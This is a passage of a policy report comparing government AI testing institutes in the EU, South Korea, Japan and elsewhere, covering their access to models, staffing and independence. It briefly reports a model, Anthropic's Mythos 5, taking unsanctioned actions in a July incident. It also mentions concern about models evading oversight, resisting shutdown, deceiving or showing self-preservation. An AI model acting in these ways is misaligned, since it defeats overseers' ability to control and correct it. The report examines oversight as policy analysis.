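The EU did obtain two leading American models in September 2026, but they went to its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for testing. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and agreed in principle in June to share it, but handed it over only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, so ENISA was testing an older version.

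There is little evidence for Clubic's claim that this was one of the first practical uses of the AI Act. Clubic cites Article 55, which lists developers' duties, but the right to demand a model comes from Article 92, and the Commission has not said that it used that article. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes a negotiation. The new powers may have helped even if the Commission did not invoke them, since Anthropic delivered the model about five weeks after they took effect. But US export controls had also held up access during the summer, so it is hard to tell what led to the delivery.

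The EU had been in a much weaker position in May. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting the model, and would not say whether they had formally asked for it. UK AISI had already tested it under a voluntary arrangement. This counts in favour of the British approach, though the Commission could not yet compel anyone.

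Compulsory access might not have solved the problem, because an American developer would probably obey a US export ban over a European or British demand. An EU official told AFP that a similar delay could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

The Act's reach before a model's release is also unclear. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing and development. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. That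 power would depend on a loss of control, so Regnier's answer does not establish a right to routine pre-deployment testing.

In July, the Office published a report from a forum of more than 100 experts. The report warned that companies' internal use of unreleased models leaves public authorities with an incomplete picture of what frontier AI can do.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would help with the problem if developers agreed. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone would still leave evaluators without important evidence. Developers decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy for reporting such choices, without requiring developers to make them in a particular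 way. This would cost little compared with running more tests, and evaluators could use the reports to see where a developer's own testing was likely to be weak.

### Few people for a large job

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other reports from that summer, including *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), put the safety team at 35 to 37. AFP gave a total of about 125 in October, but that figure may be old, since Transformer had published nearly the same number a year earlier.

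The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, describes the extra staff as if they were already coming. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. If all 38 new posts went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, about half that number. UK AISI, which has no enforcement duties, had more than 100 technical experts in October.

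The Office's budget is harder to compare because the founding decision gave no total. The money comes out of existing budgets, so the Commission can add to it without a new law or reduce it without much public notice.

Recruitment has been slow, and more money would only partly fix this. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. UK AISI can pay more than normal civil service rates. The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Its hiring procedures take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The Office has still attracted some strong people, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

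Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole Office, ran it during that time. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced Abate's appointment about 20 months later.

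Critics conclude that the Office lacks the technical capacity to match its legal powers. They are right about independent testing, and the lack of any published evaluation fits their view. Their criticism applies less clearly to the Act as a whole, because the Act makes developers do most of the testing and documentation, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger oversight, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few staff on those companies and use its powers early. She thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

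The Office also has to choose which risks to examine, because its staff of about 38 can't examine every one in depth. Touzet suggested starting with areas such as cyber risks, without neglecting biological risks or loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not devote all its enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control just because they were in the news. Following either piece of advice would mean neglecting some risks.

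### Promoting AI and policing it

Under the January 2024 decision, the Office must both enforce the AI Act and support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that makes the EU more competitive. On 15 July 2026, less than three weeks before enforcement began, the Office published the expert forum's report on how Europe could compete in frontier AI. According to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026), the participants included nine European developers, among them Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, and the Office promised to work on carrying out the recommendations. The Office may therefore later have to investigate companies that help to shape its industrial policy.

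Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, faces the same tension. She has proposed talks with frontier laboratories to "pace" the technology's growth. On 30 November 2026 she also said that Europe was behind in building frontier models and needed to "speed up", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

These aims push the Office in different directions. A wish to help European companies could make it lenient towards Mistral and strict with OpenAI, while pressure from Washington could make it lenient towards OpenAI. The second danger currently looks greater, because most frontier developers are American and the Commission negotiates with their government on trade and security.

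Zenner and Koomen (2026) write in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* that, under other EU laws, the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the United States was threatening tariffs, and that von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine on Google in early 2026, after competition officials had prepared it. The Commission does not always give way, however, and in July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital competition law. President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Nobody has reported similar interference under the AI Act, but the Commission has not yet announced a case in which anyone would have much reason to interfere.

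Some experts want to move enforcement out of the Commission. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) covers one paper proposing this. The most ambitious version of the proposal would transfer the Commission's powers over AI, online platforms and digital markets to a single European agency. Such an agency could focus on enforcement without also promoting European companies or negotiating with Washington. But the Court of Justice's Meroni doctrine limits how much discretion EU institutions can give an agency, and deciding whether a model's risks justify withdrawing it requires a lot of discretion. National governments also tend to defend their own regulators.

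Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen propose two steps. In 2027 the EU would create a forum for its digital regulators, which the Commission would chair without a vote. During the 2028–2034 budget period the EU would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which mainly manages funding programmes, into an enforcement agency that could investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. They chose this agency partly because nobody has a stake in defending its present form. However, the Commission creates executive agencies to carry out tasks on its behalf, so the converted agency would have little independence unless new legislation also loosened the Commission's control.

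The Commission's public replies have mostly avoided the question of who should enforce the rules. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose", and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Both statements could be true of the Act even if the Commission were too exposed to political pressure to use it. The omnibus also went against the agency proposals, as a Council of the EU document lists centralising oversight in the AI Office among the omnibus's aims.

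Benifei has asked more modestly for political backing, operational independence, money and technical staff for the existing Office. The Commission could provide some of this itself, for example by publishing evaluation results on a fixed timetable or separating the safety unit from the teams that promote AI. It would not need a treaty change or a new agency to do so, but a later Commission could reverse these arrangements just as easily.

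## Institutes placed inside existing bodies: South Korea, Japan and others

The cheapest way for a government to create a testing institute is to give the title to part of an organisation it already funds. A minister picks a laboratory or agency, announces that it will host the institute, and appoints a head. The host lends researchers, gives them desks and computers, and usually keeps paying their salaries. Nobody has to draft a bill, and the institute doesn't need its own accounts, personnel office or building. The United States did much the same in 2023 when it put its institute in NIST.

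South Korea and Japan both placed their institutes inside existing bodies in 2024, and several other governments have done something similar. Most of them have no frontier developer at home, which partly explains why they started small. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation bodies in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions it compared, all outside the United States and China. Only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings. South Korea comes closest to a second exception, because its law gives some power over developers to a ministry, though not to the institute.

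### South Korea: eight researchers on loan

Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister, announced the Korean institute in May 2024, in the week of the AI summit that South Korea and Britain held in Seoul. It would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. According to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), Lee said that language models could produce anything from medical devices to deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell the good applications from the bad. Sorting good applications from bad is a much broader job than testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and the institute's remit later became more specific.

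The institute opened six months later, on 27 November, in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, with Kim Myuhng-joo as its first head. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the institute would lead the country's research on AI risks, including misuse and loss of control.

ETRI had lent the institute eight people. The government planned to have 18 there by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, compared with about 130 in Britain, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper linked the shortage to the institute's status as an ETRI affiliate. This is only partly fair, since borrowing ETRI's staff helped the institute open quickly, and the government could have paid for more posts there. Pay was probably a harder problem. Britain could hire good people more easily because it paid up to 200 million won a year, or roughly $140,000,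 according to the newspaper.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's three sections cover policy and international cooperation, evaluation, and research. Its page *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that might need managing at national level, such as models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. These are similar to the risks that UK AISI was set up to examine.

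But the Korean institute also has a job that ministers did not give the British one when they split up the 2023 taskforce. One of the three aims in the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* is to support Korean AI companies on safety, and its policy section offers them a consulting service. Kim promised that AI companies would face no obstacles to expanding overseas. Helping companies can be a good way to learn how their systems work, and a small company may have nobody else to ask. This help becomes awkward when the institute has to test a product that its consultants helped prepare, particularly if the company hopes to sell that product abroad.

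### What the AI Basic Act gave the institute

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the act came into force on 22 January 2026. It combines national strategy, support for industry and regulation. Article 12 covers the institute. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists the institute's functions as "analyzing risks, developing safety evaluation standards and technologies, and cooperating internationally on AI safety". According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's stated purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI.

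Article 12 permits the science minister to run the institute but does not require the minister to do so. The minister could stop running it, or let it shrink to a handful of people, without breaking the law, but would need the National Assembly's approval to change the functions listed in the article. The act does give the institute a "legal foundation", as press and legal summaries usually say, but it protects the institute's functions better than its existence. A full statutory body would have legal protection for both.

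The article does not give the institute compulsory access to models either. The act's powers over companies are in other articles and belong to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which would use them roughly as follows:

1. Under article 32, a company whose AI system is above a set threshold must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and have a system for handling safety incidents. It must send the results to the ministry.
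2. Under article 40, if the ministry discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a complaint about one, it can demand data from the company or send officials to inspect its records.
3. If the officials confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop it or put it right.
4. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

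Digital Today reports that a system meets the threshold in the first step only if it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights on a large scale. Few Korean systems are likely to qualify, so the duty matters mainly for foreign developers. The act applies to companies abroad whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea.

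These powers are much weaker than the EU's. The ministry can demand data when it suspects a breach, but article 40 does not clearly let it test a model itself, whereas the EU's AI Act has a separate article for that. The maximum fine is less than a sixth of the British salary that The Asia Business Daily quoted, so no large developer would comply just to avoid paying it. A public order to correct a safety failure would embarrass a company more, and the company might also lose government customers.

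The system is still untested. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the government would not investigate or penalise companies for at least a year, so not before late January 2027.

It is also somewhat unclear whether Korean law requires anyone to have a model evaluated. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction they studied outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but elsewhere in the same paper they count article 30 of the Korean act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. In the official English contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the article is headed "Support for verification and certification", which better fits the view that Korea imposes no such duty.

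Schwab and colleagues also point out that the act refers to fundamental rights, public health, critical infrastructure and similar interests, but names no catastrophic risk, such as weapons or loss of control. The institute's work on weapons and human oversight is therefore its own choice under a general remit to analyse risks, and a later director could drop it without a change in the law.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that is generally sceptical of broad technology regulation, wants the National Assembly to amend article 12 by replacing the computing threshold with a mandate for the institute to test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the results. ITIF argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk. This is at least partly right, because a smaller model can be dangerous in a hospital and a very large one may be harmless. Testing products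 after release would also suit an institute that cannot compel access, since it could often buy them.

This proposal's weakness is that testing after release cannot warn anyone about a model that gives real help with a weapon until the model is on sale. The National Assembly could give the institute the new mandate and keep the threshold, but a staff of about 30 could not do much work on both.

### Japan: a small office with twelve ministries

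Japan's institute is nine months older than South Korea's. Then prime minister Fumio Kishida ordered its creation at the government's AI Strategy Council in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency for digital skills and cybersecurity overseen by the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute now also calls IPA the Innovation Platform Agency.

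Many other parts of government have a say. In an overview dated July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) counts 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. They work through three levels:

- A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety.
- A steering committee, chaired by the institute's executive director, decides on projects.
- The secretariat does the daily work, with teams for strategy, evaluation and research, and security.

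The participants include the defence ministry, the police and the national security secretariat, so the institute can consult experts on weapons and crime. The related organisations include four research institutes, among them RIKEN, Japan's best-known scientific laboratory, which have agreed to do joint research and give advice. A unit of about 30 people could not hire that range of expertise. But the police and the agriculture ministry want different things from AI, and a council of this size may settle on work that nobody objects to.

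The institute's publications suggest that this has happened to some extent. It has produced guides to evaluation, red-teaming, data quality and AI incident response, and a handbook for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. Its working groups bring businesses together to discuss AI in healthcare and robotics. This work is useful to companies that want to use AI safely, but the overview lists no test of a named frontier model, while UK AISI had tested more than 30 by October 2025.

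Akiko Murakami, the executive director, remains group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. Sompo uses AI but does not build frontier models, so her conflict of interest is smaller than that of an executive at a developer. She still has another demanding job while heading a national institute. Ian Hogarth also kept his existing job when he took over the British taskforce.

In a briefing on the need to strengthen Japan's institute, the Cabinet Office described the institute's budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American institutes. The American institute itself had only about $10 million a year, which suggests that Japan had spent very little.

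### Japan's 2025 law and the expansion that followed

Japan's parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, but the law did much less for the institute than the Korean act did. It mainly promotes the development and use of AI. Its four chapters cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan, and a strategic headquarters to direct policy. None is devoted to the institute, which still has no statutory basis of its own and no right under the law to demand a model.

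The law has helped the institute indirectly, through the national plan. Article 18 requires the government to produce an AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. A draft of the plan said the institute should "immediately" roughly double its staff of about 30, according to The Legal Wire.

A second plan followed less than seven months later because AI agents had advanced so quickly. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) promises to "fundamentally strengthen the functions of AISI". It calls for more technical staff and better evaluation facilities. The institute is to examine frontier models "proactively" to deter threats to national security, and to assess their cybersecurity capabilities. It will also collect and share information from abroad about vulnerabilities and incidents.

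This brings the Japanese institute's work much closer to that of UK AISI. The plan promises the expansion without setting a staff target or budget, so its progress is hard to judge. Hiring may be the main obstacle, as it has been in Brussels and Washington.

The plan also requires ministries to set up ways to feed evaluation results into their rules, guidelines and operations, which could matter as much as the extra staff. If this works, a finding that a model can be tricked into leaking data could change the rules for every ministry that uses the model. Having 12 ministries involved would then be an advantage, because the people who need to act on the finding would already be taking part.

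Government purchasing may give these findings some force without new legislation. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline that applies only to companies that sell generative AI to the Japanese government. It requires them to test their systems before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert they interviewed said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". That may be true of Japanese companies that deal with the same officials every year, but such guidance is less likely to sway an American developer that has not yet decided whether to let the institute see its next model.

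In the second plan, the government also promises to keep reviewing the 2025 law as risks grow. A later cabinet could use such a review to give the institute a statutory basis, but it could also write a third plan with different priorities. The institute's expansion depends on the second plan, and the government replaced the first within a year of writing it.

### Five more ways to use an existing body

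Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia also built their institutes out of existing organisations. None of the five institutes has its own statute or any power to enforce its findings.

| Country | Where it sits | How it began | Where its money comes from | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designated the centre in 2024 | The centre's research funding | Methods for testing whole AI systems |
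| Canada | The federal industry department | Government promised it in April 2024 and founded it that November | C$50 million over five years | Government-directed and academic research |
| France | Spread across state laboratories and agencies | Government decision, 31 January 2025 | Its members' own budgets | Coordinating evaluation research and security expertise |
| India | Spread across universities and research institutes, led by the IT ministry | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme | Research projects and safety tools |
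| Australia | The federal industry department | Ministerial announcement, November 2025 | The department's budget | Technical advice to ministers and regulators; testing |

**Singapore** has concentrated on the products people use. A bank's chatbot may be built on a well-behaved model and still reveal one customer's records to another because of how the bank connected it to its database. Testing the model alone would miss that fault. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a piece in which the Singaporean institute explains how evaluators can build realistic test environments and combine automated scoring with human judgement. Schwab and colleagues note that Singapore's testing guides are detailed but wholly voluntary. The government's only firm commitment, made in its 2023 national strategy, was to test frontier models itself.

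**Canada** has the clearest budget of the five. Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives it as C$50 million, an average of C$10 million a year. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one organisation runs the academic research and another, the National Research Council, does the research that government requests. The council had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. In 2026 the government promised in its "AI for All" strategy to expand the institute, which has since become the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. The expert did not expect Canada to pass a general AI law, because the government's priority was to commercialise the technology.

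**France** set up its institute, INESIA, without giving it legal personality, so INESIA cannot employ anyone, sign a contract or own a computer. Its members do these things instead. They include the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. France had already chosen Inria and LNE for this work by July 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The arrangement avoids duplication, but each member can withdraw its people when its own work becomes urgent. INESIA's published advice to evaluators with limited resources is to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run quick, light tests before committing to expensive ones.

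**India** has spread the work even more widely, among universities that can study many languages and uses of AI that a laboratory in London or San Francisco would probably overlook. But testers may have only a few days with a model before its release, and a group of universities with separate staff and computers would struggle to organise a serious test in that time. India's voluntary 2025 guidelines recommend human approval before AI takes critical actions.

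**Australia** was the last of the five to name an institute. Its strongest testing rules come from the state of New South Wales, which requires its agencies to use a framework to assess whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. Schwab and colleagues counted 25 Australian provisions on evaluation, 13 of them from New South Wales. The federal institute can advise agencies on these assessments, which are very hard for a hospital or transport authority to do alone.

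### China's association

China has a network of existing organisations rather than an institute inside a single body. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, includes universities, laboratories and research institutes, among them Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The members keep their own staff, budgets and research programmes. The association mainly gives foreign governments and researchers a Chinese counterpart to talk to.

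Like France's institute, the Chinese association has no large organisation of its own. But the French government set up INESIA to coordinate public evaluation work, whereas leading Chinese experts and institutions built the association partly on their own initiative, and it has no comparable public testing mandate. Some of its members also develop AI models, so they know the technology well, but the association could not easily act as an outside examiner of its own members. China's regulators have separate powers over AI services, which they can use without the association.

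### A network that needed members

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Centre for Future Generations observed that the Seoul agreement left each government to decide what an institute was and how it should work.

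Several governments joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes before they had an institute, and membership gave them a reason to name somebody quickly. The network's founding *Mission statement* (2024) allowed this by admitting "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. South Korea's institute opened six days after the network's launch. France created INESIA ten weeks after the launch, and Australia took another year to announce its institute. Kenya was a founding member but still had no named institute in the survey by Schwab and colleagues. India, which has an institute, is not on the list of members.

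The network was one reason among others for these decisions. Canada had promised an institute before the Seoul summit, and Japan had already opened one. But naming an institute is an easy way for a government to gain visible membership in the network, even before the institute has tested anything. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how much testing the world can do.

The founders gave the network four tasks: research, testing, shared guidance and inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members can run joint tests and share results "as appropriate", but they don't have to. Japan has led joint testing. Joint testing can help small institutes a great deal, because a Japanese team can check whether a model's safeguards work in Japanese and a Korean team can do the same in Korean, without either building every test from scratch.

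In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as one of several. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February and the United States in June, and Canada would follow in 2026. Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept the word.

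Members evidently no longer agreed that "safety" described their common work. The Biden administration had used the word to cover discrimination as well as weapons, while its successor associated it with censorship and regulation. "Measurement" describes what testers do without specifying which dangers they should look for, so it avoids the argument. The new name probably made it easier for the American centre to stay in the group. It also made the group's purpose less clear to outsiders, since models can be measured for commercial reasons too.

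The network's first guidance document, completed in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, fits the new name. It is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, keep proper records, and draw out a model's full ability. These choices matter because two institutes can give the same model the same test and report very different scores if one allows more time or better tools.

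Agreeing on what a test result means is harder. Schwab and colleagues found that governments increasingly ask for tests but seldom specify what would count as passing one. The 2024 mission statement included shared approaches to interpreting tests, but UK AISI's summary of the new guidance mentions only how to run and analyse them. Agreeing on method could still make it easier to agree on limits later, because governments cannot set a common limit on a score they each calculate differently. The members plan to work next on testing agents.

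### What a host provides and what it costs

Speed is the clearest advantage of using an existing body. Japan opened its institute about two months after the prime minister's order, and South Korea took six months. In Britain, the business case for a new arm's-length body could take that long. An existing body also has a reputation, security arrangements and relations with other laboratories, which a new organisation would have to build.

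A large existing staff is a less reliable advantage. ETRI and IPA employ many people, but most of them have other work, and few have tested a frontier model. South Korea's institute started with eight people on loan, and Japan's had only about 30 nearly two years after it opened. Researchers on loan may also return to their old laboratories just as they are becoming good at the job. Partnerships such as Japan's with RIKEN give an institute access to many more experts, but only when those experts have time.

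The host's priorities matter as much as its staff. ETRI exists to develop technology, and the ministry responsible for South Korea's institute also promotes the AI industry. ITIF put the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, about three times the previous year's, and very little of that can go to an institute designed for 30 people. Japan wants to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and its institute sits in an agency overseen partly by the industry ministry. These aims can shape which projects get staff and which have to wait, even if neither government suppresses a finding.

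A government can make an institute less dependent on its host without moving it elsewhere. It could give the institute a separate line in the national budget, so that the host cannot spend the money on something else, and let the institute's director hire outside the host's pay scales. South Korean law already sets out its institute's functions, and could be amended to require the minister to run the institute instead of only permitting it. These changes would cost much less than creating a new agency.

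They would not solve the problem of access. The most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, and in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 even from UK AISI, which had far more staff and experience to offer in return for access than a smaller institute does. A smaller institute can still test openly released models, products sold in its own country and systems its government wants to buy, since these tests require little help from the developer.

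South Korea may soon give its institute a more demanding job. Once the pause on enforcement ends, the ministry will be able to question developers about the risk assessments they submit, and it will need people who can tell whether an assessment is thorough. The act allows the ministry to entrust some tasks to other bodies. If it entrusts this work to the institute, the institute's findings will carry more weight, but companies may become less willing to ask its consultants for help.

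## How independent these bodies are, from governments and from AI companies

Governments fund all the main testing institutes and can replace the people who run them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, suggests judging the independence of a proposed oversight body by who can remove its members and who pays them. By those criteria, the institutes depend on their governments and are fairly independent of AI companies. But testers also need models to examine and the freedom to report what they find, and they depend mostly on the companies for the models.

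The table scores five bodies on how well they are protected from interference. A high score means only a legislature could remove the protection. A medium score means a published plan or settled practice would make interference awkward, and a low score means a minister, an official or a company could interfere at will.

| Body | Appointing and removing the head | Setting the budget | Deciding on publication | Getting models |
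|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Low: ministers and their officials control the post | Medium: published plans run to 2029–30, but ministers can revise them | Medium: it often publishes unwelcome results, but has no duty to | Low: developers can refuse |
| The US centre | Low: Commerce fills the post, under White House pressure | Low: Congress sets a yearly maximum but no minimum | Low: White House officials reportedly halted its assessments | Low: developers can refuse |
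| EU AI Office | Low: the Commission chooses its own officials | Low: the Commission funds it from wider budgets | Low: the Commission decides, and need not publish | High: the AI Act gives the Commission compulsory access |
| South Korea's institute | Low: the AI Basic Act does not protect the post | Low: it relies on its host laboratory | Low: its legal functions include no duty to publish | Low: only the ministry can demand data |
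| Japan's institute | Low: no statute protects the post | Low: the national plan promises growth but no sum | Low: it has no duty to publish, and ministries help choose its projects | Low: it can only ask |

Seventeen of the 20 scores are low. UK AISI does best on money and publication, but a new minister could end both advantages without a vote. The only high score is for the EU's power, but the Commission's leaders, not the evaluators in the safety unit, control how it is used.

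The table leaves out instructions about what to test because the five bodies barely differ on this. None has a clear legal right to refuse such an instruction. Although South Korean law sets out its institute's functions, it defines them broadly enough for a minister to move staff from work on one risk to another.

### What comparative studies have found

Researchers who compared the first institutes worried mainly about their independence from companies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. It reports criticism that such institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing organisations and are too close to industry. Close relations with companies gave the British and American institutes early access to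 models, but might also make governments less willing to regulate. The paper suggests that the institutes be open about their work and leave enforcement to other agencies.

Interference by an institute's own government was not a main heading in the 2024 study, but it is now hard to leave out. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) describes government-housed bodies as politically fragile, citing the US AI Safety Institute as one that was "dismantled and repurposed". "Dismantled" is too strong, since the institute kept its agreements with developers and went on testing. Stressing the weaknesses of the alternatives also supports the paper's proposal for a new research institution outside government. Still, its general point fits the events of 2026 better than the 2024 study does.

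The Ada Lovelace Institute has followed the British case for longest, and its view of UK AISI's technical work has improved. In May 2024 its *Safety first?* argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for new statutory powers and tests of AI systems in the settings where people use them. For a related study, its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. They concluded that evaluations were useful but could not establish safety on their own, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. By July 2026 the institute credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity, but found that it still relied on companies' cooperation and had little connection to regulators who could act on its results (summarised in MLex's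 *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

The newest comparison covers a kind of dependence that the table misses. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators are independent only if they can choose their methods and report their findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep doing so over time. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of the international network's ten members in three joint tests. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed. Evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent.

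The joint tests followed a similar pattern, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no published record shows them running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not tell whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. But a country that joins the network mainly to get independent evidence may be relying on institutes in London or Singapore for the results.

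### Whether voluntary access makes a tester cautious

An institute that depends on a developer's consent has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers relying on industry's infrastructure face this pressure even when nobody censors them. A tester might soften a conclusion, agree to a short deadline or postpone an awkward question.

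Access is often limited even when developers cooperate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. About a year later, UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. A run on the Zero Energy range could take most of a day, so one badly configured test could use up a good part of a four-day window.

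Outside testers also usually have "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not examine how it works inside. Access can be black-box even when the model's safeguards are switched off. With "white-box" access, testers can inspect the model's internal activity and train it further, which gives them a better chance of finding abilities that it does not show in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues warn that limited access raises the risk that testers will miss dangerous abilities. Wider access also has drawbacks, since a leak could expose a company's designs or the weak points in its safeguards, and the company's staff must spend time supporting the testers.

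A developer can also refuse access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, two months after the briefing to MPs described in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the wider interruption reported later that month at 17 days.

This gives UK AISI reason to be cautious, but does not show that it has been. The strongest evidence would be a critical finding that it had softened or dropped to please a company, and no such case is public. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI also reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in its July incident, which reflected badly on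 the company. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so withholding it from UK AISI does not look like punishment for the institute's work.

The Zero Energy result is a weaker test of UK AISI's willingness to contradict a developer, because it supported the rating OpenAI had already given its models. A stronger test would be a case where the developer considers a model safe to release and the institute does not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a public body and a company reach different assessments.

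### Whether trust gets a tester further than compulsion

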